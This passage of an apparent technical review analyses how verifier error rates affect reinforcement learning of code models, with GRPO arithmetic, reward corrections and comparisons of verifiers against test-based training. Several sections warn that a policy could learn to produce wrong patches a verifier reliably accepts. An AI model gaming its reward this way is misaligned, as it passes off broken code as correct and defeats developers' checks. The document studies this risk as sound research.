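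The engine's acceptance doesn't guarantee that two programs behave the same either. The engine checks whether the conclusion follows from the listed facts, but nothing checks whether those facts are true of the code. If the language model lists the same wrong fact for both programs, the engine can approve a pair that behaves differently. Sistla and colleagues suggest extracting the facts with a conventional program analyser but leave this to future work.

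## How much verifier error training can tolerate

Every verifier makes mistakes, so its usefulness for training depends on how those mistakes affect the update. The simplest case is a verifier with random errors, meaning that the chance of a mistake depends only on whether the rollout is correct. On average, random errors weaken the update without changing its direction, but they harm training on hard tasks more than one would expect from the verifier's accuracy.

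### The average effect of random errors

Let *a* be the false positive rate and *b* the false negative rate. A wrong rollout then earns an average reward of *a*, and a correct one earns 1 − *b*. The gap between them is 1 − *a* − *b*, compared with 1 for a perfect verifier. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so only this gap matters. Averaged over the verifier's mistakes, and before GRPO divides by the standard deviation,

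update = (1 − a − b) × update with a perfect verifier

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) bases its theory of training on this factor, which statisticians call Youden's index, or J. If J is positive, training makes correct rollouts more likely, and verifier errors only slow it down. If J is zero, the average update is zero, and if J is negative, training makes the policy worse.

Ugare and Chandra's verifier made 14 mistakes on 100 correct and 100 wrong patches. However those mistakes were split between the two groups, *a* and *b* add up to 14%, so J is 0.86. If its errors were random and as common during training as in this evaluation, the average update would be 14% weaker than if the tests were run.

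GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't reverse the direction either. A correct and a wrong rollout in the same group get different advantages only if the verifier accepts one and rejects the other, and the group's standard deviation is the same whichever one it accepts. The verifier accepts only the correct one with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) and only the wrong one with probability *ab*, and the difference is again 1 − *a* − *b*. The division does change how strongly each task counts, because errors affect the standard deviation differently on easy and hard tasks.

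A single group can be affected much more than the average. In the earlier example of eight rollouts, two of them correct, a perfect verifier gives each correct rollout an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If the verifier also accepts the wrong rollout C, three rewards are 1, the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484. The correct rollouts, A and B, then get +1.29 each, as does C, and the other five get −0.77 each. The correct rollouts' combined advantage falls from 3.46 to 2.58, and a third of the total positive advantage goes to C.

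If the verifier instead rejects the correct rollout B and makes no other mistake, A gets +2.65 and B gets −0.38, which sum to 2.27. In this group, one false rejection does slightly more damage than one false acceptance. But with six wrong rollouts and two correct ones, the verifier has three times as many chances to accept a wrong rollout as to reject a correct one.

### Where the formula stops applying

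Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, use the same model of errors. They state that it assumes the two error rates are the same for every task and rollout, and that the chance of a verifier error depends on nothing in the rollout except its correctness. They acknowledge that real verifiers violate these assumptions, for example when a stock phrase makes a language model more likely to accept an answer.

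A verifier that reads code will probably repeat its mistake on the same patch, so the mistake does not average out. J then describes only the average over all rollouts. If the verifier nearly always accepts a particular kind of wrong patch, that kind earns as much reward as correct code, and the policy may learn to produce more of it.

Even random errors can lower the policy's final accuracy if training includes the usual penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the policy. Rad and colleagues show that training with this penalty settles where the push from the rewards balances the pull towards the earlier copy. A smaller J weakens the push, so the policy settles closer to where it started. A fixed training budget has a similar effect, because a slower run makes less progress towards the same result before the budget runs out.

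### Why the base rate matters

The table shows the effect of false positive and false negative rates of 7% when training uses groups of eight. The second column extends the earlier base-rate arithmetic to a base rate of 5%. The last two columns compare this verifier with a perfect one on the average update and on the number of groups needed for an equally reliable update.

| Base rate | Accepted rollouts that are correct | Size of the average update | Groups needed |
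|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93% | 0.86 | 1.4 times as many |
| 10% | 60% | 0.81 | 2.0 times as many |
| 5% | 41% | 0.80 | 2.9 times as many |

The last column is a rough estimate that ignores any similarity between rollouts other than whether they are correct. It rises quickly because errors add noise to groups that would otherwise produce no update. At a base rate of 5%, all eight rollouts are wrong in 66% of groups, and a perfect verifier would produce no update from those groups. With a 7% error rate, the verifier gives all eight rollouts the same verdict in only 38% of groups. Most of the extra updates come from groups with no correct rollouts.

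The second column matters more if the verifier selects rollouts for the model to imitate. If 5% of 10,000 rollouts are correct, the verifier accepts 465 of the 500 correct ones and 665 of the 9,500 wrong ones. A model that imitates all 1,130 accepted rollouts learns from more wrong examples than correct ones, and nothing counteracts the wrong ones.

Reinforcement learning also uses the 8,835 wrong rollouts that the verifier rejected. If GRPO compared all 10,000 rollouts as one group, each accepted rollout would have an advantage of +2.80 and each rejected one −0.36. The advantages of all the wrong rollouts, accepted and rejected, would add up to about −1,290, and those of the correct rollouts to about +1,290. Training would still favor correct code overall, even though most of the accepted rollouts were wrong.

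This works only if the wrong rollouts that the verifier accepts resemble the wrong ones it rejects, so that discouraging the rejected ones also discourages the accepted ones. Random errors guarantee this resemblance, but systematic errors do not.

Imitation can also recover from random errors if the developers collect new rollouts after each round. A model that exactly reproduced the mix of correct and incorrect rollouts the verifier accepted would go from succeeding in 5% of attempts to 41% after one round and 90% after two, because each round starts from a higher base rate. Training repeatedly on one fixed set of accepted rollouts would leave it at 41%.

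### Tasks the policy never solves

If all eight rollouts on a task are wrong, a verifier with a 7% false positive rate accepts at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.93⁸, or 44%. With a perfect verifier, the group would produce no update, so any update from such a group is due to verifier error. If the verifier accepts exactly one rollout, that incorrect program gets an advantage of +2.65.

GRPO doesn't shrink advantages caused by verifier errors. Because it divides by the group's standard deviation, the squared advantages in a group of eight rollouts add up to eight whenever the verdicts differ, whether or not the accepted rollouts are correct. If the errors are random, the false updates cancel out over many groups, because every wrong rollout is equally likely to benefit. Until then, they move the policy in arbitrary directions.

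Larger groups are more likely to contain a false acceptance, and 69% of groups of sixteen would have at least one. Lowering the false positive rate makes this much less likely. At a rate of 1%, only 8% of groups of eight would contain a false acceptance. Skipping every group with exactly one acceptance would remove most of the updates caused by false acceptances, but it would also discard the policy's first real successes on hard tasks.

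False negatives cause the same problem on tasks the policy always solves. If *b* is 7%, the verifier rejects at least one correct rollout in 44% of groups of eight. If it rejects only one, that rollout gets an advantage of −2.65. So whether false positives or false negatives do more harm depends on how good the policy is. In Rad and colleagues' theory, if there are no false negatives, the share of wrong rollouts late in training falls as 1/t², where t is the number of steps, but with false negatives it falls only as 1/t. Cutting the share to a quarter therefore takes four times as many steps with false negatives, rather than twice as many.

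### Whether AUC and calibration predict success

Shum and colleagues argue instead that a verifier's AUC and calibration determine whether training works, and that testing how well it picks the best of several rollouts is not sufficient.

Their case for AUC fits the analysis above. A wrong rollout that scores higher than a correct one pushes the update in the wrong direction, and AUC measures how often this happens. For a verifier that answers yes or no, AUC even gives the same information as J:

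AUC = (1 + J) ÷ 2

For yes-or-no verdicts, a J of 0.86 corresponds to an AUC of 0.93. GPT-5.4 had an AUC of 0.759 on Zeng and colleagues' patches. If they computed it from yes-or-no verdicts, its J would be 0.52, and the average update would be about half as strong as with the tests. For graded scores, the average update depends on how much higher correct rollouts score, on average, than wrong rollouts for the same task. An AUC that pools rollouts from many tasks doesn't measure this difference.

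The case for calibration contains a mistake. Let r be a rollout's score, c its correctness (1 or 0), and g the direction in which training would move the policy's parameters to make that rollout more likely. Shum and colleagues claim that if the scores are calibrated, then

average of r × g = average of c × g

The right-hand side is the update with a perfect verifier, and a calibrated score does not always match it, even on average. If a policy solves a quarter of its attempts, a verifier that scores every rollout 0.25 is perfectly calibrated. The left-hand side is then 0.25 times the average of g, which is zero because the probabilities of all possible rollouts must add up to 1. The right-hand side is generally not zero. Under GRPO, identical scores make every advantage zero, so the policy learns nothing.

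The error is replacing c with r inside the average. Calibration means that r matches the share of correct rollouts among those with the same score. But correct and wrong rollouts with the same score generally have different directions g, and the replacement removes this difference, which the policy should learn from.

A verifier can do well on both calibration and pooled AUC and still be unable to help a policy learn. The verifier in the earlier two-task example has an AUC of 0.90 and a calibration error of zero, but it gives every rollout its task's solve rate, so it cannot distinguish good rollouts from bad ones within a task. SWE-RM does worse on both measures, yet it can help a policy learn.

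Shum and colleagues also claim that poor calibration always makes the update more variable. But halving every score of a calibrated verifier makes its calibration worse and cuts the variance of their update to a quarter.

The evidence comes from comparing two verifiers that were about equally good at picking the best of 32 rollouts. Training improved steadily with verifier A and collapsed with verifier B. A's AUC was 0.095 higher than B's, and its calibration error was about a third of B's. But the verifiers also had different training data. A's had two correct rollouts for every wrong one and came from several policies and sources, while B's had one correct rollout for every four wrong ones and came from a single policy and source. The comparison therefore can't show whether calibration, ranking or something else caused the collapse. Repeating the training with B's scores rescaled to be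 calibrated, but kept in the same order, would test the effect of calibration alone.

### Correcting for known error rates

If developers know the error rates, they can adjust the rewards. The *backward correction* of Cai and colleagues replaces the verifier's reward r with

corrected reward = (r − a) ÷ (1 − a − b)

With a false positive rate of 0.1 and a false negative rate of 0.2, the corrected reward is 1.29 for an accepted rollout and −0.14 for a rejected one. Correct rollouts then average 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, which is 1, and wrong ones average zero. The correction removes the bias, but individual rewards are still noisy. If J (one minus the two error rates, or 0.7 here) is small, dividing by it makes the rewards very large and the updates erratic.

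The *forward correction* needs only the false negative rate. It multiplies each rollout's direction g by a weight:

weight = b if accepted, b − 1 if rejected

In the same example, the weights are +0.2 and −0.8. They average zero for correct rollouts, because 0.8 × 0.2 cancels 0.2 × 0.8, and −0.7, or −J, for wrong ones. Training therefore pushes down the probability of wrong rollouts. It applies no average push to correct ones, but they become more likely because the probabilities must add up to 1. The average update is again J times the clean one.

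GRPO's usual normalisation cancels both corrections. They only shift and rescale the two possible reward values, and subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation undoes this. Cai and colleagues therefore put the corrected values directly into the update.

This also changes which groups the policy learns from. When all eight rollouts in a group are rejected, the forward correction gives each one −0.8, whereas ordinary GRPO would ignore the group. Some of the benefit may therefore come from dropping the normalisation rather than from knowing the error rates. Training with perfect rewards and the same weighting scheme would help separate the two effects.

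Cai and colleagues tested the corrections on mathematics problems, not code. With random errors at the rates in the example, both corrections improved on uncorrected training and came close to training with clean rewards. In a harder test on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, they set the false positive rate to 20% and the false negative rate to 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others. The same answer to the same question always got the same verdict. Uncorrected training lowered average accuracy on six benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%, although J was positive for every format. Accuracy rose instead to 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one.

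They also used real verifiers. A rule-based checker supplied the rewards, and a small language model rechecked a random sample of the rejected answers to estimate the checker's false negative rate. The table gives average accuracy on the six benchmarks, in percent.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 20.3 | 45.2 | 12.6 | 25.2 |
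| Rule-based checker | 31.6 | 50.8 | 15.9 | 41.1 |
| Language model as judge | 27.0 | 49.6 | 8.7 | 29.6 |
| Checker with appeals | 30.1 | 51.2 | 14.1 | 39.3 |
| Appeals and forward correction | 33.7 | 53.2 | 17.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction gave all four models their best average, 1.4 to 2.4 points above the checker alone. Letting the small model overturn rejections without the correction was worse than the checker alone for three of the four, perhaps because some of the rejections it overturned were correct. The language model judge did worse than the checker for all four models and left Llama-3.2-3B below its starting point.

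Coding verifiers would need a different way to estimate the error rates. Developers could run tests on a sample of rollouts from repositories with working environments, but the rates may differ in repositories without them. The rates can also change as the policy improves, and Li's correction did more harm than good when it used rates from an agent's previous version. Cai and colleagues found that a wrong estimate of *b* had fairly little effect on the forward correction, but that overestimating the error rates made the backward correction worse.

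### Coding experiments with injected errors

Rad and colleagues tested their theory by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems. They ran the tests and then randomly flipped some of the results, separately for each rollout. They used groups of eight rollouts and no penalty for drifting from the starting policy, and ran each setting five times. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt. The table shows the share solved after 1,410 training steps.

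| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Problems solved | Share of the clean run's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% | 100% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% | 73% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% | 40% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% | 23% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% | 8% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% | – |

As the theory predicts, the gain is roughly proportional to J, and the policy collapses when J is negative. The theory also predicts that every run with a positive J will eventually reach the same accuracy, but Rad and colleagues acknowledge that these runs were too short to test that.

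False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J. Rad and colleagues say this supports their result about late training, but that result predicts faster progress when there are no false negatives, the opposite of what happened. A better explanation may be that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. This policy starts out solving about one attempt in eight, so if all the errors are false negatives, the verifier accepts very few rollouts and the standard deviation is smaller. In groups of eight, this makes the average update about 25% larger than if all the errors are false positives. For a policy that solves most of its tasks, false positives would produce the larger updates.

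In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) studied whether it matters how the errors are grouped. They trained Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B on MBPP, with 374 training and 90 validation problems. The reward was the share of a problem's three tests that a program passed. The table shows the final average reward on the validation problems, scored by running the tests, after training with a 10% error rate.

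| What the errors flip | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results for a whole group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's results for a whole group | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All results for one rollout | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Single test results | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Before training, the two models scored 0.487 and 0.609. Most of the runs with errors used only one or two random seeds, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. Still, both models did better when errors affected a whole group than when they affected rollouts separately.

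A likely reason is that flipping all the rewards in a group reverses every advantage but leaves identical rewards identical, while flipping rewards separately can make them differ. Groups in which every rollout deserves the same reward are common once the policy solves most of the problems. If each of the eight rollouts in such a group has a 10% chance of a flip, 57% of these groups end up with a false difference. A verifier that judges one patch at a time can also produce false differences, so the rows for separate flips are more relevant to execution-free rewards.

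Other papers cite Plesner and colleagues for the claim that training tolerates 15% noise. That figure applies to whole-group flips, and Plesner and colleagues are more cautious in the current version of their paper, where they write that they have not established a tolerance threshold. At 20% noise, the average for Qwen3 8B was within one point of the clean runs, but the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

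They also replaced the test run with a language model that read the code and the tests and predicted the results. With a 30-billion-parameter verifier, Qwen3 8B ended training at 0.869, close to the 0.884 it reached with real tests. With a four-billion-parameter verifier, it peaked at 0.704 early in training and ended at 0.652. Both verifiers recognised more than 90% of the passing results, but a larger share of the smaller one's predicted passes were wrong. These results come from single runs on short exercises where the verifier could see the tests, so they provide little evidence about repository patches.

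### Experiments that found more harm

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of imperfect verifiers, and some of the results are much worse than one would predict from J. Lv and colleagues flipped all the rewards for a fraction of the questions. Qwen2.5-7B lost less than four points on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 when rewards were flipped for 40% of questions, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J was still 0.4. El Mansouri and colleagues flipped each reward independently and found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending largely on the model. They trained without the usual clipping of large changes, and restoring it recovered about six points in a short test.

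Zhu and Kang used the model's own wrong answers as the reference answers, so the model was consistently rewarded for mistakes it already made. When all the references were wrong, accuracy on MATH-500 was nine points lower than with clean training. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than how common they are.

However, persistent errors do not always cause much damage. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) used the errors that real tests make instead of injecting artificial ones. It trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 MBPP tasks with rewards from either the original tests (about three per task) or newer ones (about 105 per task), using five seeds of 400 steps each. A wrong program that passes the original tests passes them every time, so these errors never average out.

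The original tests inflated the reward during training by 8.37 points. But on held-out tasks, the policy trained with the stricter tests was only 0.20 points better, and Zhang puts the upper limit of the difference at 0.75 points. False acceptances occurred from the first training steps and did not become more common. An audit found real bugs in about 48% of the falsely accepted programs. The rest failed the stricter tests for other reasons.

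One explanation is that rewarding a particular wrong program on one task teaches the policy little about other tasks. A fault that earns reward on many tasks could do more damage. Zhang's models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and he makes no claim about larger models or longer training.

### What a reliability threshold could mean

Ugare and Chandra's claim that their verifier is close to "the reliability needed" could mean at least three things, and each sets a different requirement.

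The weakest requirement is that the rewards contain a useful signal. If errors are random, this only requires a J above zero, far below 0.86. Even a verifier with a false positive rate of 50% and a false negative rate of 30% would qualify. If that is enough for training, most verifiers in the literature met the requirement long before March 2026, but the collapse of Llama-3.1-8B shows that a positive J does not guarantee that training will work.

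A stricter requirement is that a policy trained on the verifier's rewards ends up as good as one trained on test runs. Whether a given accuracy is enough depends partly on how many rollouts are correct. With random errors of 7%, training needs about 1.4 times as many groups for an equally reliable update if half the rollouts are correct, but almost three times as many if only 5% are. On repository tasks, where Zeng and colleagues measured an average of 38 minutes per rollout, the extra rollouts could cost more than building the environments would have. Parity doesn't require a perfect verifier, though, because tests also make mistakes. If they accept 30% to 36% of strong agents' wrong patches, as the rough estimate from Yu and colleagues' data suggests, their J is at most 0.70.

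The strictest requirement is that long training runs stay safe. This depends less on the verifier's average error rate than on whether the policy can find a kind of wrong patch that the verifier reliably accepts. If one in a thousand rollouts produced such a patch, a test on 200 patches would include none of them about 82% of the time, but the 7,680 rollouts that Zeng and colleagues timed would include about eight. A verifier could therefore score 93%, or even 100%, on Ugare and Chandra's 200 patches and still be unsafe to train against.

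## What happened when models were trained on these rewards

Four of the groups whose verifiers appear above used them to train policies, and three also trained the same policy on test results for comparison. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved before and after training. It includes two verifiers that Zhu and colleagues took from other groups, the general-purpose reward model SkyworkRM and the code-specific AceCodeRM.

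| Source | Policy | Reward | Benchmark | Before | After | After training on tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B | Text similarity | SWE-bench Verified, repair only | 5.4 | 34.8 | – |
| Shum and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B | SWE-RM plus tests | SWE-bench Verified | – | 54.8 | 51.8 |
| | | SWE-RM | Four other agent benchmarks | – | 25.9 | 25.5 |
| | | Weaker verifier | Four other agent benchmarks | – | 14.5 | 25.5 |
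| Zhu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | CodeScaler | Four sets of short problems | 24.96 | 38.56 | 37.01 |
| | | AceCodeRM | Four sets of short problems | 24.96 | 33.19 | 37.01 |
| | | SkyworkRM | Four sets of short problems | 24.96 | 29.33 | 37.01 |
| | Qwen3-14B | CodeScaler | Four sets of short problems | 31.79 | 43.35 | 39.12 |
| | | AceCodeRM | Four sets of short problems | 31.79 | 38.17 | 39.12 |
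| | | SkyworkRM | Four sets of short problems | 31.79 | 35.08 | 39.12 |
| Zeng and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B, fine-tuned | Dockerless | SWE-bench Verified | 60.6 | 62.0 | 62.4 |
| | | Dockerless | SWE-bench Multilingual | 47.7 | 50.0 | 51.3 |
| | | Dockerless | SWE-bench Pro | 35.3 | 35.2 | 35.7 |

Where a row covers four benchmarks, the figure is their plain average.

### Learning to repair from text similarity

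Wei and colleagues ran the earliest of these experiments, in February 2025. They trained Llama-3.3-70B for 1,600 steps, with 16 rollouts for each of 32 issues per step, and rewarded similarity to the reference patch. The trained model scored 41.0% on SWE-bench Verified, but that score depends on running code. The model wrote 500 patches for each task, and a selection procedure ran up to 30 model-written tests to choose one. With 20 patches per task, the score was 33.6%.

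The table shows a simpler measurement, in which the model receives the right files and makes one attempt. Much of the rise from 5.4% to 34.8% came from better formatting, so it is a poor measure of how much the model's repairs improved. Only 12.2% of its answers had the required format before training, compared with 95.6% afterwards. Among the answers in that format, 27 of 61 (44%) were correct before training and 174 of 478 (36%) afterwards. This drop doesn't mean that the repairs got worse, because the untrained model may have managed the format mostly on easy tasks.

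For a fairer comparison, Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the same Llama model to imitate worked solutions, using data that started from the same pull requests and also included general training data. This model learned the format just as well (96.2%) but solved 29.6% of the tasks, 5.2 points, or 26 tasks, behind the model trained by reinforcement learning on text similarity. The reinforcement learning model also improved from 76.2% to 79.9% on HumanEval+, a set of short Python functions unrelated to any reference patch, while the imitating model fell to 73.2%. The reward therefore seems to have taught more than formatting and the wording of patches. Wei and colleagues did not train a model on test results, so it is unknown how much less effective this reward is than tests.

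### Verifiers that pick well and train badly

Shum and colleagues compared two verifiers, A and B, before settling on SWE-RM. Using A to choose among a policy's rollouts raised the share of tasks solved by 4.7 points, and using B raised it by 4.5, but training with B collapsed.

Choosing a rollout uses only the highest score, but a training update uses all of them. Suppose a verifier scores two correct rollouts 0.95 and 0.10, and six wrong ones 0.90, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40. Its top choice is correct, but under GRPO the two correct rollouts get advantages of +1.25 and −1.96. These sum to −0.71, so the wrong rollouts' advantages sum to +0.71. Verifier B likewise gave some correct rollouts unexpectedly low scores and some wrong ones high scores.

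Zhu and colleagues' results contain a similar mismatch, which they don't discuss. They trained smaller versions of CodeScaler. For each verifier, they measured how well it picked the best of eight programs and how well Qwen3-8B did after training on the verifier's scores. Both columns are average percentages over the four sets of short problems.

| Verifier | Solved when picking the best of eight | Solved by the trained policy |
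|---|---|---|
| SkyworkRM, 8B | 41.17 | 29.33 |
| AceCodeRM, 7B | 40.48 | 33.19 |
| CodeScaler, 4B | 39.82 | 37.20 |
| CodeScaler, 1.7B | 38.16 | 35.40 |

The full-size CodeScaler was ahead at both picking programs and training models. The two small CodeScalers were the worst at picking, yet they trained better models than the remaining reward models did, partly because the CodeScaler runs gave invalid code a reward of zero. Adding the same check to SkyworkRM, along with the transformation that keeps rewards for valid programs above zero, raised the score of the model trained with it to about 32.0%. That is still below the 35.40% reached with a CodeScaler a fifth of SkyworkRM's size.

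The rest may come from the rollouts used to train the verifiers. CodeScaler's training pairs came from Qwen3-8B itself, working on the same problems, while the programs in the picking test came from another model, ReasonFlux-Coder-7B. If this difference matters, developers checking whether a verifier will work as a reward should test it on rollouts from the policy they plan to train.

### Adding a verifier's score to the test result

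For their main experiment, Shum and colleagues used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model that uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. They first fine-tuned it on recorded rollouts, then trained it on tasks from two public collections, SWE-Gym and SWE-rebench, with 16 rollouts per task. They left out tasks that were too easy or too hard. Their algorithm, GSPO, computes advantages as GRPO does but limits changes in the probability of a whole rollout rather than of each token.

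They compared four rewards: tests alone, SWE-RM alone, a weaker verifier alone, and a hybrid of tests and SWE-RM. If s is SWE-RM's score, between 0 and 1, the hybrid reward is

- 1 + s if the patch passes the tests
- −0.5 + s if the policy did not finish
- s otherwise

Under the hybrid reward, a passing patch gets at least 1 and a failing one at most 1, so SWE-RM's score cannot lift a failing patch above a passing one and only ranks patches with the same test result. In the first section's example of eight rollouts, the two correct ones, A and B, score 0.90 and 0.60, and the wrong rollout C scores 0.70. With the scores alone, C's advantage is +1.04, higher than B's +0.68. With the hybrid reward, B's advantage is +1.43 and C's is +0.06.

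When every rollout in a group fails the tests, however, only SWE-RM's scores and the penalty for unfinished rollouts determine the update. SWE-RM's mistakes can therefore distort the hybrid reward most on the hardest tasks.

The policy trained with the hybrid reward solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for the policy trained with tests alone. It also scored higher on each of the other four benchmarks.

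| Reward | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Multi-SWE-bench Mini | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | 22.4 | 35.7 | 20.0 | 32.5 |
| SWE-RM alone | 20.4 | 33.0 | 18.8 | 31.3 |
| Tests alone | 20.0 | 33.3 | 18.5 | 30.0 |
| Weaker verifier alone | 12.0 | 21.0 | 10.0 | 15.0 |

The consistent lead makes it likely that the hybrid reward helped. But besides using SWE-RM, the hybrid reward penalises rollouts that the policy leaves unfinished, whereas Shum and colleagues describe the test-only reward as a plain 1 or 0. Some of the three-point lead may therefore come from the penalty rather than from SWE-RM. A run with tests and the penalty but without SWE-RM would settle this. The hybrid reward also needs every task's environment and tests, so it doesn't help anyone who wants to train without them.

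*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* provides some independent support for combining the two signals. Its refined rewards also rank passing rollouts above failing ones, and it reports consistent improvements for Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench-Live.

Only the run that used SWE-RM as its sole reward bears on whether a reward model can replace tests. On each of the four benchmarks above, it scored within 1.3 points of the run rewarded by tests, and it scored higher on three. On SWE-bench Verified, it improved the policy faster at first but did less well later in training, which Shum and colleagues attribute to errors in SWE-RM's scores. Their comparison on the other four benchmarks omits the starting model, so the close results there don't show how much either reward improved the policy, or whether it improved at all.

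The weaker verifier produced a policy that solved about half as many tasks. Shum and colleagues call this verifier "poorly calibrated", but it also differs from SWE-RM in almost every other way. It learned from 5,000 examples instead of about 100,000, with two wrong rollouts for every correct one instead of the reverse. Its examples came from a single collection of tasks, none came from the Qwen policies, and its AUC was lower. The result is good evidence that a bad verifier can ruin a training run, but it doesn't show that poor calibration was the reason.

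### Short programs, where the verifier beat the tests

CodeScaler is the only verifier in the first table that clearly outperformed tests when used alone. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on DeepCoder's 24,000 contest problems for 250 steps. The 8B model's average rose by 12.05 points with tests and 13.60 with CodeScaler. The 14B model's rose by 7.33 with tests and 11.56 with CodeScaler.

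The larger of the two leads may be partly due to a weak comparison run. The 14B model trained on DeepCoder's tests solved 75.45% of MBPP, slightly less than the 8B model trained the same way. It also solved less than the 14B models trained on the machine-written tests of KodCode (78.39%) and rStarCoder (77.54%), although DeepCoder's tests are supposed to be the best of the three. CodeScaler still leads by an average of 3.6 points on the other three benchmarks.

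Zhu and colleagues attribute CodeScaler's lead over tests to its more detailed scores. This is plausible for hard problems, where test rewards often produce no update. Qwen3-8B solved only 5% of CodeForces problems before training, and CodeScaler's lead was largest on those problems, at 3.2 points.

But the comparison leaves out the earlier run with test rewards that produced CodeScaler's training pairs. The policy trained on CodeScaler therefore benefits from two rounds of training on DeepCoder, one more than the policy it was compared with. Zhu and colleagues later extended the CodeScaler run to 650 steps, and the policy kept improving on problems scored by tests. They did not extend the comparison run, which might have closed the 1.55-point gap if it had been given as many extra steps as were used to produce CodeScaler's data.

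Training on other problems is a better check of whether the verifier can replace tests, because CodeScaler has not seen test results for them. On KodCode, training with CodeScaler beat training with the dataset's own tests by 1.72 points for the 8B model and 1.71 for the 14B model. On rStarCoder, it led by 0.64 and 2.18 points. Both datasets' tests are machine-written and have gaps, so the results suggest that a verifier built from good tests can do better than poor tests. They don't show that it would match good tests on new problems.

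The last experiment added 20,000 problems without tests, which GPT-4o wrote by combining concepts from existing contest problems. Zhu and colleagues report an improvement of 14.64 points over the untrained model "without requiring any test cases". Most of that improvement comes from the original 24,000 problems, since CodeScaler had already gained 13.60 points on those alone. Adding the new problems raised the score by 1.04 points, from 38.56% to 39.60%, with most of the gain on CodeForces and a slight drop on CodeContests. The new problems may have had little chance to help, because if this run also lasted 250 steps with 128 problems in each, it covered 32,000 problems, fewer than the 44,000 available.

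Training on the larger set went badly with the other verifiers. With SkyworkRM, the policy's answers rapidly grew very long, its reward dropped, and training collapsed. The best version saved before the collapse solved 30.98%. With AceCodeRM, the policy deteriorated throughout training without collapsing and ended at 32.43%, below the 33.19% reached by training on DeepCoder alone.

CodeScaler started as a copy of SkyworkRM, so the DeepCoder runs that used these two reward models with the same validity checks differ mainly in CodeScaler's extra training on test-labelled programs. That training raised the policy's score from about 32.0%, five points below the test-based run, to 38.56%, 1.5 points above it.

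### Repository patches without an environment

Zeng and colleagues used Dockerless first to select rollouts for imitation and then as a reward. For the first stage, they collected 16,000 rollouts of an agent attempting SWE-Rebench-v2 tasks in the bare Linux image. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on the 4,000 with the highest Dockerless scores and compared it with models fine-tuned on other selections.

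| Rollouts imitated | SWE-bench Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6 | 41.3 | 32.3 |
| All 16,000 | 58.8 | 41.3 | 31.9 |
| 4,000 at random | 58.2 | 44.3 | 32.0 |
| 4,000 with the highest scores | 60.6 | 47.7 | 35.3 |
| 4,000 collected with environments | 60.0 | 48.3 | 33.9 |

Imitating randomly selected rollouts helped on Multilingual but had little or no benefit on the other two benchmarks. Selecting rollouts by score gave better results on all three, about as good as imitating rollouts collected in full environments.

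For the second stage, they started from the model in the fourth row and ran GRPO for 50 steps, with eight rollouts per issue. The next table gives the changes from that common start in percentage points. Its last column converts them into a number of tasks out of the 1,531 in the three benchmarks (500, 300 and 731).

| Reward | SWE-bench Verified | Multilingual | Pro | Net change in tasks solved |
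|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | +1.8 | +3.6 | +0.4 | +23 |
| Dockerless | +1.4 | +2.3 | −0.1 | +13 |
| DeepSWE Verifier | 0.0 | −0.4 | −1.2 | −10 |

Reinforcement learning with Dockerless produced a little over half the gain that it produced with tests. Zeng and colleagues describe the final Dockerless model as matching environment-based training, and its scores of 62.0, 50.0 and 35.2 are close to the 62.4, 51.3 and 35.7 from tests. But both models started from the same place and their scores changed little during reinforcement learning, so they would have been close whichever rewards were used. The final model's improvement over the original Qwen3.5-9B, 8.7 points on Multilingual, also comes largely from the imitation stage.

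The comparison with tests changes both the reward and the environment. The policy trained on test results worked in full environments, where it could run the project's code, while the other two worked in the bare image. Any shortfall against tests could therefore come from Dockerless's mistakes or from the more limited environment. To separate these causes, developers could let the policy work in the bare image and then test its finished patches in the full environment. In the comparison with the DeepSWE Verifier, both policies worked in the bare image, so only the reward differed.

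Zeng and colleagues also tested their models in the bare image, which is closer to using them on a codebase that nobody can build. Reinforcement learning with Dockerless raised the three scores there from 52.0 to 53.8, from 41.0 to 42.3 and from 29.4 to 30.6, a net gain of 22 tasks. They give no bare-image scores for the policy trained on tests.

### What a gap of two tasks can show

On SWE-bench Verified, the policy trained on Dockerless solved 310 tasks and the one trained on tests solved 312. If p is the share of tasks solved and n the number of tasks, the standard error of a score is

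√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 500) = 0.022

or about 2.2 percentage points. The 95% interval around 62.0% therefore runs from about 58% to 66%.

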